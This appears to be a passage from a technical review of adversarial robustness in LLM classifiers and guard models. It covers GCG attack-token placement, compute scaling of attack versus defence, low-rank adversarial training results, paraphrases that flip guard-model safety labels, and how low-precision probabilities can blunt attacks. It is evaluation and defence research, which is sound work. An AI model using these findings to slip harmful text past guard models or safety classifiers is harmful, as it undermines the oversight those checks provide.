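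The protection depended on where the attack put its tokens. The models had trained on attacks that put them at the end of the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Moving an attack's tokens to a new position is therefore an easy way to test for overfitting to the training attack.

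Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attack and defence require. For every model size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled what an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. As an invented example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, making the attack require ten times as much computation would take 100 times as much training. Larger models started from a better position, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the models they tested.

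In 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues reported in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* that training on random added tokens protected larger models against GCG much better than smaller ones. In a later version of the work, they found that small models benefited more. They trained the models differently in the two versions, so we can't safely assume that either result applies to other models.

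He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce the cost of latent adversarial training for classifiers. They leave the original model unchanged and train a small correction to its activations:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ picks out a few directions in the activation vector $h$, and the learned $W$ and $b$ set new values along them. If $h$ is (2, 5, 1) and $R$ picks out the first entry, the correction can replace only the 2. The training attack runs on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain layers, which reduces the compute it needs. The table shows GCG's success rate on IMDB.

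| Model | Ordinary training | Full LAT | Low-rank LAT | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The savings come with a clear loss of robustness, and they depend on how closely the training attack matches attacks on the full model. With half the neurons removed instead of a quarter, GCG's success rate on Pythia rose from 33% to 89%. Removing a random quarter resulted in a 95% success rate. The training attack differed so much from attacks on the full model that learning to resist it gave almost no protection.

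The low-rank Qwen model shows another gap between training attacks and real inputs. Random added tokens fooled it 38% of the time, more often than GCG did, so a test with GCG alone would have overstated its robustness. He et al. suggest that random tokens exploit a bias towards positive reviews that neither GCG nor the training attack fully exposed.

### Guard models and paraphrases

Guard models, which screen a chatbot's answers for harm, can fail without any attack. In *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos), one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 98% but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%, which counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased a set of answers and counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer changed the label. They then fine-tuned each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer nearly the same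 score.

They also tried rescaling the confidence with a temperature. This can't change a label at a 50% threshold, because scores above 50% have positive logits, scores below it have negative ones, and the division keeps the sign. Yet some of the reported flip rates fell dramatically, as the results for ShieldGemma 9B show:

| Score of the original answer | Original model | Rescaled | Fine-tuned |
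|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 38.9% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 25% to 75% | 50.0% | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| 75% or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Below 50% (unsafe) | 59.4% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| 50% or more (safe) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

Rescaling moved answers between the first three groups. At the fitted temperature of 5, a score of 20% becomes 43%, so the answer moves from the first group to the second, but its label stays the same. The last two rows use the actual threshold and show no improvement. Fine-tuning did change labels, reducing flips among answers rated unsafe but slightly increasing them among answers rated safe. The same happened in four of the other five guard models. The overall effect depends on how many answers are rated safe and how many unsafe.

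Some of the flips may also be correct. A small language model checked the paraphrases, but on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, according to human judges. One example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still lets authorized people in. Human checks of altered sentences are as necessary here as for synonym attacks.

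### Which checks carry over

| Check | Classifier built on a language model | Model that writes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Use as before | Replace with tests of usefulness and over-refusal |
| Meaning of the altered text | Use as before, and check that added text keeps the label | Replace with human checks of whether answers are harmful |
| Equal attack limits, unseen attacks, repeated runs | Use as before | Use as before, with the same template, decoding and judge for both models |
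| Recalibration | Use as before | Rescale only the scores that guide the attack |
| Proof of robustness | Possible for narrow sets of changes | Needs a precise rule for what counts as harmful |

How extreme confidence affects attacks on large models remains largely untested. None of these studies reports rescaling a large model's logits and then repeating the attack. Dékány and colleagues varied the temperature used to generate answers, and *Guarding the Meaning* rescaled guard models without attacking them.

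Two things suggest that guard models would show the effect too. First, the fitted temperature for the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models reached 5, the highest value allowed, which suggests strong overconfidence. Second, large models often run in lower-precision number formats. In bfloat16, the format used for ShieldGemma, any probability above about 99.8% rounds to 1. This happens at a logit gap of about 6, compared with about 17 in single precision. An attack guided by these probabilities could therefore fail at much lower model confidence than against DeBERTa, unless the software switches to a more precise format before computing the probabilities.

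GCG should be harder to stop this way because it aims for a chosen wrong answer. For a two-class model with a logit gap of $g$, the loss on the wrong label is

$$\log(1 + e^{g}) \approx g \quad \text{when } g \text{ is large}$$

If a change reduces the gap from 35 to 25, this loss also falls from 35 to 25, and the attack can detect the improvement, while the loss on the correct label stays almost exactly zero. But aiming for a chosen answer can hide errors in another way. Beyer and colleagues point out that many attacks on chatbots aim for a fixed opening phrase. A model that would naturally word a harmful answer differently then looks more robust than it is.

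Recalibrating a chatbot also takes more care than recalibrating a classifier, because rescaling its scores can change randomly sampled answers, though not greedy ones. A tester should therefore rescale only the scores that guide the attack, then generate the answers at the temperature the deployed model uses.
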